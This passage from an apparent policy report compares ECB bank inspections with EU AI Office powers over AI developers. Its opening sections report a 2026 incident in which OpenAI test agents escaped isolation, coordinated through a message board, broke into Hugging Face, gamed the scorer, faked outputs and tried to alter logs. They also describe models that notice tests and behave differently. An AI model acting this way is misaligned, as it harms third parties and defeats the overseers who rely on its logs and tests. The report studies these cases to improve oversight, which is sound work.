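OpenAI's agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test in separate, closed-off environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the agents found a way to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

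*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with help from the research organisation Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. They had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the problems. Most joined the attack to find out how the automatic scorer worked, in case it could detect this.

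*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives further dates. The table combines them with OpenAI's account to show how much the company and the public knew at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet | One team saw signs of both | Nothing |
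| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident | Security staff fixed the faults, but the leaders in charge were unaware of the message board | Nothing |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing about the attack | Nothing from OpenAI |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Someone had attacked Hugging Face |
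| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents | Its own agents were responsible | Nothing new |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted responsibility | The main facts | The main facts |

The public still did not know everything after the admission. At the end of July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had affected more outside organisations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Three weeks after OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) revealed that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May.

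### What a supervisor would have learned

The AI Office could not yet enforce its rules in July 2026. Even if it could have, it would not have learned of the attack in time from OpenAI's regular reports, because OpenAI's management didn't know about it. An incident report would also have come late. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July, so the code's five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July, four days after the public announcement.

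A well-chosen request might have done better. Suppose the AI Office had asked every developer in June to list all cases since January in which an agent had reached the internet without permission. At least one team at OpenAI could have answered. Whoever prepared the list would have had to collect cases from different teams, and might have seen what they meant. Bank supervisors often help in this way, by making a firm put together facts scattered across its departments. But the AI Office would have had to think of the question, and before July few people would have considered it urgent.

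An employee could also have used a whistleblower channel, but would have had to recognise in May that the signs were serious. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, identifies several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company has acknowledged that some could have led to an earlier response. The important signs are easier to pick out afterwards, and a supervisor flooded with reports of minor faults might have overlooked them too.

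The AI Office might also have lacked the legal power to ask. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that EU rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames. The METR investigation attributed only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which OpenAI has since released. The AI Office could therefore have had clear authority over GPT-5.6 Sol but not over the model responsible for nearly all of the activity.

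The investigation was a fair test of what outsiders can find out when a developer cooperates. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for six days, according to the opening of their report, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. That was enough to correct the common belief that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to steal answers. But their agreement with OpenAI ruled out questions about the company's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of its own investigation. A supervisor would have wanted to ask about all three, and under Article 91 the developer cannot choose the questions.

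The investigators also had to allow for false records. More than 7% of the transcripts contained output that agents had deliberately faked, though the fakes the investigators saw were harmless trials and easy to spot. Agents also tried to alter their activity logs, but the investigators saw no sign that the agents had succeeded in changing the original transcripts. Greenblatt reports that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, a supervisor that depends on a developer's logs needs to know whether the models could have edited them.

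Other developers may have had similar problems without noticing. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had the evidence but did not look for it until a competitor announced a problem. A supervisor could have told every developer to make the same search in the same week.

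The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of experts that the UN set up, says in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The panel describes how fields such as aviation deal with this problem, but it makes no recommendations. The problem is a good argument for collecting incident reports in one place. The AI Office could do this for the EU, but it would need foreign authorities to share their reports.

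*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives two explanations of what went wrong in July. The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it worries more that the way developers now train agents can give them aims nobody intended and lead them to hide what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. If they are right, a supervisor should concentrate on whether the company isolates its tests and follows up on warnings, which is familiar work for bank inspectors. These checks would have been worthwhile in July under either explanation, but they would not be enough if models learn to get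 around good controls as well as bad ones.

### Models that notice they are being tested

Banks tidied up their holdings before the 2014 review because their staff knew it was coming. An AI model may itself recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, even if its developer is honest. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

The agents in the July incident knew they were taking a test and often reasoned about how to satisfy the scorer, which OpenAI calls metagaming. They changed what they did because they believed the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, though OpenAI's version never did. A model that believed its examiners were looking for dangerous conduct might behave well until the test ended.

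Suppose a model breaks its safety rules in 2% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of tasks that it suspects are tests. If it is suspicious in 95% of tests, the testers will observe this rate:

(0.95 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 2%) ≈ 0.2%

About two violations would appear in 1,000 tests, compared with about 20 in 1,000 real tasks. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimated violation rate more precise, but no closer to the rate in real use.

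Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. An outside tester therefore needs information from the developer even to judge how far to trust its own test.

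METR expected extending this method to more capable models to take considerable work. The method also assumes that a model writes down the reasoning that matters, so it would not reveal that a model knew it was being tested if the model could work this out without writing it down.

Supervisors could rely less on artificial tests by examining records of real use, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. They could also compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, much as bank supervisors compare a credit model's predicted defaults with the defaults that followed. However, records of real use contain customers' private data and are available only after the model is in use, inside the developer or outside it.

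### Supervising a firm that must supervise its AI

Economists describe supervision as a principal-agent problem, in which the supervisor (the principal) wants the bank (the agent) to act in its interest but can't see everything the bank does. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), writing for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, argue that AI makes this problem two-sided, because the supervisor tries to control the bank while the bank tries to control its AI. Banks often can't explain how their AI reaches a decision, and fines, damaged reputations and clawed-back bonuses don't deter an algorithm.

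Danielsson and Uthemann write about banks that use AI, but their argument also applies to the companies that make it. In July, OpenAI itself lacked information, which would have added to a supervisor's difficulty in getting it. A stricter penalty for concealment would have made no difference, because during the attack OpenAI was concealing nothing that its leaders understood.

Penalties can still work indirectly, by deterring the developer rather than the model. The developer has ways to influence a model that a bank using somebody else's AI usually lacks. It can change the training, restrict what the model can access and monitor it more closely. OpenAI did all three after the incident. A supervisor could therefore hold a developer responsible for being able to see what its models are doing, and for reporting what it sees. In banking terms, poor monitoring would count as a deficiency even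 if nothing had yet gone wrong.

Danielsson and Uthemann think periodic reports and inspections are too slow for this kind of risk. They want supervisors to have their own AI, connected directly to the AI in private firms. With such a connection to an AI developer, a supervisor might learn at once when an agent reaches a network it shouldn't. That would have been useful in July, but a permanent connection to a developer's systems would also be a tempting target for hackers, and it would help only if the developer's sensors detected the event.

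### Which bank tools would work for AI

Comparison between firms should carry over best, as long as every developer's models undergo the same tests under the same conditions. Tests with the same name can differ. OpenAI's version of the cybersecurity test scored answers differently from the public version, and some of its agents had far more room to reason than OpenAI's products allow, so a competitor's score on the public version would not have been comparable. The AI Office would have to set such details for everyone, including which safeguards are switched on and how many attempts count. It should also keep some tests secret, because developers will otherwise prepare for them, as Goodhart's law predicts.

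A review like the one in 2014 could work too. The AI Office would examine all frontier developers at about the same time, repeat a sample of their safety tests and check a sample of their records against what they had reported. Abbassi's findings suggest choosing the period only after it has ended, so that nobody can tidy up in advance. The difficulty is staffing. The 2014 review used about 46 people for each bank at its peak. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in total when its powers took effect. That is about seven for each of five developers.

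The ECB reviews banks' risk models, and an AI supervisor could similarly review how developers test their own models. Because there have been so few disasters to check those tests against, the supervisor could have experts train a small model to misbehave in a known way and then see whether the developer's tests detect it. A failure to detect it would be more informative than a success, because real misbehaviour may be harder to find than anything the experts planted.

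Stress tests are the hardest tool to transfer. Supervisors could run a drill in which an agent appears to escape, and measure how long the developer takes to notice. In July, eight days passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the alert at OpenAI. Detection times would be easy to compare between companies, but they would cover only one kind of danger. A bank stress test adds up losses on mortgages, company loans and government bonds because they all reduce the same capital, and more capital protects the bank whichever loan fails. The dangers from AI have no such common unit, and catching escaped agents within minutes does not stop a developer's model from helping a customer build a biological weapon.

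## Inspecting the firm from inside

Reports and stress tests depend largely on figures that the bank prepares. In an on-site inspection, supervisors go to the bank and check those figures against the loan files, computer systems and people behind them. The ECB launched 163 inspections at significant banks in 2025, along with 77 investigations of banks' internal risk models, according to its annual report for that year. Almost 63% of the improvements it asked banks to make in 2025 came from this work.

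The AI Office can test a developer's models and ask for source code, but it has no matching right to enter the developer's offices to examine a model. The outsiders who now work inside AI developers are there by invitation.

### Planning and notice

The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018) sets out the steps of an inspection. The guide is not legally binding, and the ECB expects to publish a revised version by the end of 2026.

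Suppose a joint supervisory team worries that a bank is too optimistic about its loans on office buildings. The ECB adds the topic to its inspection plan, which it draws up at least once a year, and adopts a formal decision stating what the inspectors will examine and why. It then appoints a head of mission to lead the inspection.

The ECB usually tells the bank about an inspection a few weeks ahead, and at least five working days before the opening meeting. It can arrive unannounced, typically after an incident that needs immediate action. Before the meeting, the head of mission asks for organisation charts, written procedures, data on the property loans and a lockable room near the lending staff. At the meeting, the head of mission explains the scope of the inspection to the executive responsible for property lending.

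### Interviews, files and data

Inspectors typically spend four to 16 weeks at the bank. They interview staff and compare the answers with the bank's written procedures. At least two inspectors attend important interviews, and they can speak to any employee without the bank's contact person in the room.

Inspectors also follow individual cases through the bank. If its policy requires an independent valuation of every office building, they might trace one loan from application to approval to see whether anyone ordered the valuation. They check data by redoing calculations or asking borrowers to confirm what they owe. They can read the bank's computer systems, but they must refuse any access that would let them change records.

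Inspectors use random samples to estimate how common a problem is. Say the bank has 2,000 office loans, and inspectors pick 200 at random. If the bank has classed 12 of them as healthy when the borrower probably can't repay, the error rate in the sample is 6%, which suggests about 120 such loans in total. With a sample this small, the true number could easily be anywhere from 60 to 200. Inspectors who extrapolate like this must show the bank how they did it.

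### From the draft report to the repairs

The head of mission writes a draft report that grades each finding by its impact, from F1 (low) to F4 (very high). ECB specialists and the national supervisor check that the draft is consistent with other inspections before the bank sees it. The head then presents the results at an exit meeting, and the bank has two weeks to comment in writing. The final report includes the bank's comments and the head's replies.

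ECB on-site investigations take an average of 29 weeks from the opening meeting to the final report, down from 33 weeks in 2025, according to *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026). The ECB has shortened its reports by about 20% and plans more short inspections of narrow topics. Even 29 weeks would be slow for AI, because a developer might have replaced the model by then.

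The joint supervisory team takes over again once the report is final. After an ordinary inspection, it usually sends the bank a letter with recommendations, while binding decisions are more common after investigations of internal models. The bank draws up an action plan, and the team's coordinator tracks each fix until it is complete.

### Why the inspectors are separate from the supervisory team

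A member of the joint supervisory team can join an inspection but cannot lead it. The head of mission alone is responsible for the inspection and signs the report. The ECB uses inspections partly to check the information the joint team relies on, so the inspectors are to some extent checking the team's own work. A team that has told a bank for three years that its property lending looks sound may be slow to notice evidence against that view.

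Newcomers, however, need time to learn about the bank, and the joint team then has to absorb their findings. Mercier and colleagues explain that more members of the joint team now take part in inspections, partly to speed up the follow-up. That should make the findings easier to use but the inspectors somewhat less independent. National authorities still supply most of the inspectors, so a fresh view also depends on the ECB sending people who have not supervised the bank before.

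### When a bank refuses entry

Article 11 of the SSM Regulation lets the ECB examine a bank's records, copy them and demand explanations from its staff. Article 12 adds the right to enter its business premises. The ECB has no police force, so if anyone blocks the inspectors, the national supervisor must help them. This help can include sealing rooms and records. A supervisor that lacks the power to seal them must ask another national authority to do it.

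Some countries require a court's permission before the ECB can inspect a bank on site. Under Article 13, the national court checks that the ECB's decision is genuine and that the use of force would not be arbitrary or excessive. The court may ask the ECB for an explanation, but it may not demand the ECB's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary, so it can't shield a local bank by ruling the inspection pointless. Only the EU courts can review whether the decision is lawful.

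### Visitors, not residents

The ECB's joint supervisory team follows a bank all year, but mainly from its own offices, through reports and meetings. Its members sometimes spend a few days at the bank looking into a topic, which the ECB does not count as an inspection. The ECB's *Public consultation on a draft guide to on-site inspections* calls its inspections "point-in-time investigations", carried out within a set period. In the United States, by contrast, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal supervisor, stations examiners at the largest banks.

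The 240 inspections and model investigations in 2025 averaged about two per significant bank. Of the 163 ordinary inspections, 40 concerned credit risk, 31 internal governance and 22 IT risk. A large bank may have inspectors on site for much of the year, but they will be different teams examining different questions. Resident examiners are more likely to notice gradual changes, though they also have more time to adopt the bank's point of view.

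### Surprise inspections in Italy

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because supervisors tend to inspect banks that already look troubled. To address this problem, Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, studied how the Bank of Italy chose which small mutual banks to inspect between 2010 and 2017. Each year it first excluded the healthier-looking banks, roughly half of the total. A computer then ranked the remaining banks, about 143, by a confidential rule. The number of inspectors available in each part of the country determined how many banks they could visit. On average, they inspected 77 and did not inspect the other 66.

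The inspected and uninspected banks looked alike beforehand, so comparing them is close to running a randomized experiment. The banks didn't know inspectors were coming. A typical team had three inspectors from Rome and two from the local office, and the leader was never from the local office. The team could read loan applications and the bank's emails with borrowers, which banks do not include in their regular reports.

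After an inspection, banks reported about 3.6% more bad loans and set aside about 3.8% more for losses. Both changes came within a quarter, which suggests that the loans were already bad and the inspectors made the banks report them. Lending fell by about 2.3% and took seven quarters to recover. Weak companies accounted for the entire cut, while some healthier ones received more credit. Directors became more likely to leave the inspected banks, and the banks hired more staff for internal control. In provinces more exposed to the inspections, employment fell at first but was higher after two years, as new and healthier companies replaced failing ones.

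Part of the result for weak companies follows from how the researchers defined them. They mainly counted a company as weak if an inspected bank had reclassified its loan, and one would expect a bank to lend less to such a company. But they also compared lending to the same company by banks that had not been inspected, and checked their results with other measures of weakness. Three of the four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy, whose inspections they were assessing. These figures are from a 2020 draft by Passalacqua and colleagues, and the version the Bank of Italy published in 2021 has the same main conclusions.

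The bigger problem in applying the study to the ECB is that significant banks usually know when inspectors are coming. Large German banks used advance notice of the 2014 asset review to make their holdings look better. Planned inspections may therefore find less than the surprise inspections in Italy did.

### Failing companies in Portugal

Evidence on larger banks comes from Portugal, which agreed to special inspections of its banks in return for rescue loans from the EU and the International Monetary Fund in 2011. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2022) studies two rounds of these inspections at the eight largest banking groups, which supervisors chose by size alone. The 2012 round covered construction, real estate and closely related businesses, and the 2013 round covered nearly all company loans.

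Inspectors examined loans to 2,856 companies in the first round and 2,206 in the second, and could question the borrowers as well as the banks. They concluded that the banks needed to set aside another €861 million after the first round and €1.1 billion after the second. In total, 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors spent 153,000 hours on the two rounds, which cost perhaps €10 million.

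The researchers tested whether banks then stopped supporting "zombie" companies, which they mainly defined as companies whose debts exceed their assets. A bank may keep lending to such a company so that the company can repay its old loans and the bank can avoid reporting a loss. The study combined three comparisons: inspected and uninspected banks lending to the same company, zombie and healthy borrowers at the same bank, and the periods before and after the inspection.

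Inspected banks became about four percentage points less likely to refinance a zombie company, a large drop from a baseline of only about 20%. Within a year of the inspection, the zombies were also one to two percentage points more likely to default.

Nobody had told the banks to stop lending to particular companies. Once the banks had recognised the losses, they no longer had a reason to keep those companies from failing. The 2012 inspections changed lending only in the sectors that inspectors had examined. If the inspections had made the banks more careful in general, lending to zombie companies should have fallen in other sectors too.

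Portugal's banks were in crisis and under international pressure, so an ordinary ECB inspection might achieve less. In *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis found that banks set aside more for losses on commercial property loans after on-site ECB inspections. The increase lasted, whereas the effect of desk-based reviews was short-lived. But the ECB chooses which banks to inspect, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Italian study.

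### Testing a model under Article 92

Article 92 of the AI Act is the closest AI counterpart to these inspections. It lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must consult the AI Board before either kind of evaluation.

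In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) considers access to the model the most significant part of this power. The AI Office can request access through an API, which lets outside software send the model questions, or through other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the usual 3% ceiling on that fine, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

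Inspectors can learn different things from different kinds of access. They can use an API to see how the model responds, usually with the developer's safeguards in place. They can use source code to check whether a filter or monitor that the developer has described exists. But a model's abilities depend mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Article 92 does not mention weights. They may count as "technical means", but a developer could dispute that.

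Unlike a bank inspection, which covers the firm, an Article 92 evaluation covers the model. Article 92 gives officials no right to question any engineer they choose or to watch how staff handle a security alert. In OpenAI's July 2026 case, testing the model through an API would probably not have revealed the message board its agents had set up. An inspector who asked to see how the company kept its test environments apart would have had a better chance of finding it.

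### No right to enter for models

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the AI Office's powers as inspection powers. This is fair for models, but Article 92 has no equivalent of the ECB's right to enter premises. The Commission's implementing rules can settle how evaluations work and how it selects experts, but under EU law they cannot add a power of entry that the Act lacks.

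However, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the AI systems it supervises. Under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, these include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises. Since the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can also ask national inspectors to go in its place. An official could therefore enter a developer's Dublin office to investigate a fault in its chatbot, but not to examine the underlying model.

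EU lawmakers could have granted a broader power. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission inspect the premises of the largest platforms. Entry matters less for AI than it once did for banks, since officials can read most records remotely. But entry would let them question staff at short notice and see equipment the developer had not mentioned.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

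Some outsiders have gained this kind of access by agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made the same commitment.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees had received such access, and compared them with resident bank examiners. The arrangement therefore resembles American practice more than the ECB's. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, meaning outside organisations with continuing access inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

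| | ECB inspectors | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | EU law | Agreement with the company | Agreements with the company |
| Access | Premises, staff, records and read-only use of systems | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Reports stay confidential | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
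| Redaction | Not applicable | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Power to require changes | Yes, through the ECB | No | No |

The voluntary arrangements have the clear advantage that the public can read the results. An ECB inspection may uncover serious weaknesses that a bank's customers never hear about. METR also works inside both companies and could notice that one isolates its tests better than the other, although confidentiality may limit how far it can use one company's secrets to question its competitor.

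The agreements are weaker where a company and its assessors disagree. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, whereas a bank can't negotiate the subject of an ECB inspection. A delay in publication could also matter a great deal if the finding concerns a model about to be released. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish. In each case, the outsiders can warn the company but not stop it, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out about evaluators generally.

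### METR's review of Anthropic

On 20 October 2026, METR showed what such access can add when it published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also came to believe, from examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

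Someone who had read only the public evidence would therefore have overrated the monitoring. The disagreement about why the risk was low is just as important, because good safeguards might also protect against the next model, but limited capability won't keep the risk low if that model is much more capable.

If a bank inspector found a control weaker than the bank had claimed, the inspector would grade the finding and the joint supervisory team would track the repair. METR can publish its criticism and check again later, but nobody has to set Anthropic a deadline for fixing the problem. Readers also can't judge the withheld examples for themselves. The AI Office could ask Anthropic for them as part of its own supervision, which would build on METR's work with little extra effort.

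### What inspectors could sample at a developer

The ECB's inspection techniques suggest what officials might do with fuller access to an AI developer. The AI examples in the table are inferences from banking practice, except for the decision record, which Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

| Technique | At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Ask loan officers how they approved a risky loan | Ask engineers what they found after an outage and whom they told |
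| Following a case | Trace a loan from application to approval | Trace a release through a decision record showing who supplied evidence, who objected and who decided |
| Sampling files | Read a selection of loan files | Read a selection of agent transcripts and security alerts |
| Confirming data | Ask borrowers what they owe | Compare reported training compute with the cloud provider's records |
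| Testing models | Run a credit model through a past recession | Repeat a safety test with the safeguards switched off |

Random samples would work well for some dangers and badly for others. Since about 700 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents on the July message board joined the attack, five of their transcripts picked at random would have had almost a 99% chance of including at least one attacker:

1 − (500/1,200)⁵ ≈ 98.7%

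Anthropic's search of its own tests found only four cases of unauthorised access in about 141,000 transcripts. If each case appeared in a single transcript, a random sample of 3,000 would probably have missed them all. Its chance of including at least one would have been:

1 − (1 − 3,000/141,000)⁴ ≈ 8%

Inspectors would therefore need to search all the records for warning signs and also read a random selection. The Portuguese inspectors did something similar when they picked most borrowers at random but added a few large ones by hand. An AI model could do much of the searching, with officials reading the transcripts it flagged. They should also read some it did not, to estimate how much it had missed.

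In Portugal, banks changed their behaviour only in the sectors that inspectors had examined. A thorough inspection of an AI developer's biological safeguards might likewise do nothing to improve how the developer contains its agents. An AI inspector should vary the topics and not let the developer know which will come next.

Inspections also changed bank lending because reporting a bad loan immediately reduces a bank's capital. A developer that learns its monitoring misses half of dangerous actions doesn't automatically lose capital. It might fix the problem anyway, out of concern for safety or its reputation, but the supervisor can't rely on the mechanism that worked in Portugal.

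### Keeping the weights on site

Officials can do most tests without access to a model's weights. They might need the weights to find out what the model could do if a thief retrained it to ignore its safeguards, or to look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Both tests would be difficult through an ordinary API.

Copying the weights to the AI Office would be dangerous. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring, and nobody could recall the copy. If five developers each sent their best model to Brussels, the AI Office would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and it would have to match the security of all five companies.

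Examining the weights at the developer's premises avoids creating another copy. Inspectors could bring their own tests, run them on machines cut off from the internet and take away only the results. The ECB's rules already cover some of the practical details. Its inspectors follow the inspected bank's security rules as far as the inspection allows, work in a locked room and cannot alter the bank's data. A developer could reasonably ask for two people to be present whenever anyone handles the weights.

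But the developer would own the machines, and it might show inspectors a safer model than the one it uses. To guard against this, it could give the AI Office a digital fingerprint of the weights whenever it starts using a new model. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it would change if even one number in the weights changed. Inspectors could recalculate it on site, then compare the model's answers with those from the version customers use. The developer might also record the inspectors' tests and train later models to pass them, so the inspectors would have to erase the machines before leaving and save some tests for the next visit.

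The same inspection could also check the security of the model weights. In 2025, the ECB began a programme of threat-led penetration testing at significant banks, in which testers imitate real attackers to find weaknesses. A similar exercise at an AI developer could show whether an outsider, a dishonest employee or one of the company's own agents could copy the weights without anyone noticing.

Article 92 gives the AI Office no right to enter a developer's premises, so it would need the developer's agreement to work on site. Developers have good reason to agree, because the AI Office might otherwise ask them to send the weights somewhere less secure. If a developer refused, the AI Office could ask for remote access that leaves the weights on the developer's machines. That would be safer than moving them, but the connection would give hackers another way in.

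## Supervisory culture, staffing and capture

An inspector who finds badly valued loans still has to confront the bank, and the inspector's superiors have to stand by the finding when the bank complains. How reliably they do so depends on supervisory culture. Outsiders can observe that culture in how readily staff challenge a firm, how far they rely on judgment rather than checklists, and whether superiors support them in a dispute.

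The ECB had to create a common supervisory culture quickly. It did so with detailed procedures, which it has since been trying to loosen. The AI Office is starting with a few dozen specialists and hardly any past cases, and AI developers can pay those specialists far more.

### Ability and will

Before the 2008 financial crisis, most countries had broadly similar banking rules but supervised their banks differently. *The Making of Good Supervision: Learning to Say "No"*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Elliott, Narain and colleagues (2010), distinguishes a supervisor's ability to act from its will to act. Ability comes from money, legal powers, good organisation and working relationships with other agencies. Will means being ready to intrude on a firm's decisions, question conventional wisdom and take unpopular decisions in time.

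A supervisor can have the will to act but not the ability, or the reverse. *Clinical supervision* (Woods, 2026), a speech by the head of the UK's bank supervisor, gives an example of will without ability. In the 1920s Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, believed that overseas businesses bought by Barclays and Lloyds put both banks at risk. He had no power to make them sell, so he denied the overseas businesses access to the Bank's facilities, with little immediate effect. By contrast, the national authorities that barely scrutinised the sale of ABN AMRO in 2007 had the power to object but little wish to use it.

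Elliott and colleagues consider the will to act harder for supervisors to develop than the ability to act. The will to act requires a clear mandate, independence combined with accountability, skilled staff and some distance from the industry. Supervisors also need public support when they say no during a boom, because their warnings look least necessary then.

A later IMF summary (2015) reports that more than a third of 120 country assessments found standards unmet in several areas, even in some of the most advanced economies. The 2010 paper attributed this to a lack of both ability and will. The assessments are better evidence that supervision was weak than of why it was weak, because will is hard to measure separately from ability. Adrian, Melo and colleagues (2023) still gave the same two requirements in *Financial Stability Needs Supervisors With the Ability and Will to Act*.

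### One manual for many traditions

The ECB hired about 1,000 people when it began supervising banks, mostly from national supervisors and from its own monetary policy staff. They brought different habits. The French authority, for example, had pressed for an intrusive approach with independent inspections, according to Villeroy de Galhau.

To bring these traditions together, the ECB used mixed joint supervisory teams, changed their coordinators regularly, and wrote a common manual for the supervisory review. In this review, a team collects data on a bank, and a computer calculates a starting score for each risk from a fixed list of indicators. The team then adjusts the scores using what it knows about the bank. Finally, a separate unit compares the results for similar banks and questions any that look inconsistent.

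Other ECB specialists examine one topic at many banks at once, which lets them compare the banks. Buch (2024), in *European banking supervision at ten*, counts such comparisons among the main advantages of European supervision over national supervision.

A detailed manual was a sensible choice in 2014. An Italian and a Finnish supervisor who had never worked together could follow the same steps, and a bank could not easily complain that another had been treated more leniently. But after years of following the manual, supervisors may become better at completing its steps than at noticing what it leaves out.

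### What the 2023 review found

At the ECB's request, outside experts began a seven-month examination of its supervisory review in September 2022. Their report, *Assessment of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process* (Dahlgren, Himino and colleagues), drew on more than 85 internal documents, over 70 meetings, and a survey of 460 supervisors and 320 people from banks.

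The experts were positive about the system overall and credited it with making banks more resilient. They found no evidence that supervisors had given good scores to banks that later failed, but few significant banks failed in those years, so this was not a demanding test of the scores.

Their main criticism was that the process took up too much of the supervisors' time. One yearly cycle could last 14 months. Teams had to assess many risks in detail every year, whether or not anything had changed, and the ECB's software made them fill in questionnaires on every risk area. They also had to copy information about banks' progress into the software by hand. A team worried about a bank's computer systems would therefore spend much of its time describing parts of the bank that raised no concerns.

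Staff also had reasons to avoid using their judgment. Some feared legal challenges or personal liability, and the ECB had not made clear how much legal risk it would accept. Some of the experts' interviewees worried that more discretion would leave junior supervisors responsible for hard decisions without support. Most scores were close to 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). The experts suggested basing scores on how well a bank corrects its weaknesses, partly because supervisors would then risk less embarrassment by awarding a 1.

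The ECB was also better at issuing demands than at following them up. In 2022 it issued about 5,500 measures that did not concern capital or liquidity, roughly 49 per bank, and most addressed low-risk findings. About 12,000 such measures were open at the end of a typical year, and missing a deadline did not automatically lead to a stronger response.

The survey suggests that supervisors were even less happy with the process than banks were, as about 48% of supervisors disagreed that it was efficient, compared with 29% of bankers. Supervisors were divided over the remedy. About 36% wanted more judgment, 32% more consistency between banks and 31% no change. Just over 44% of staff thought the process supported the right supervisory culture. The survey was open for less than two weeks and its respondents may not be typical, but the division among supervisors is large enough to suggest that many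 did not see the manual as a burden.

### The reform and its results so far

*What got you here won't get you there*, the title of the ECB's 2023 interview with Fernando Restoy, one of the experts, sums up their advice. They wanted the ECB to publish a description of its supervisory culture and train staff with real cases in which leaders had accepted the consequences of setting priorities. They also recommended a clear escalation ladder, from non-binding recommendations to sanctions.

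Reuters' *ECB told not to take banks' word for it when assessing risk* (2023) described another recommendation as the most notable. The ECB based capital requirements partly on each bank's own assessment of how much capital it needed, and the experts wanted it to do more of this work itself. Their advice addressed culture as well as method, since a supervisor who starts from the bank's figure may find it harder to reach a very different one.

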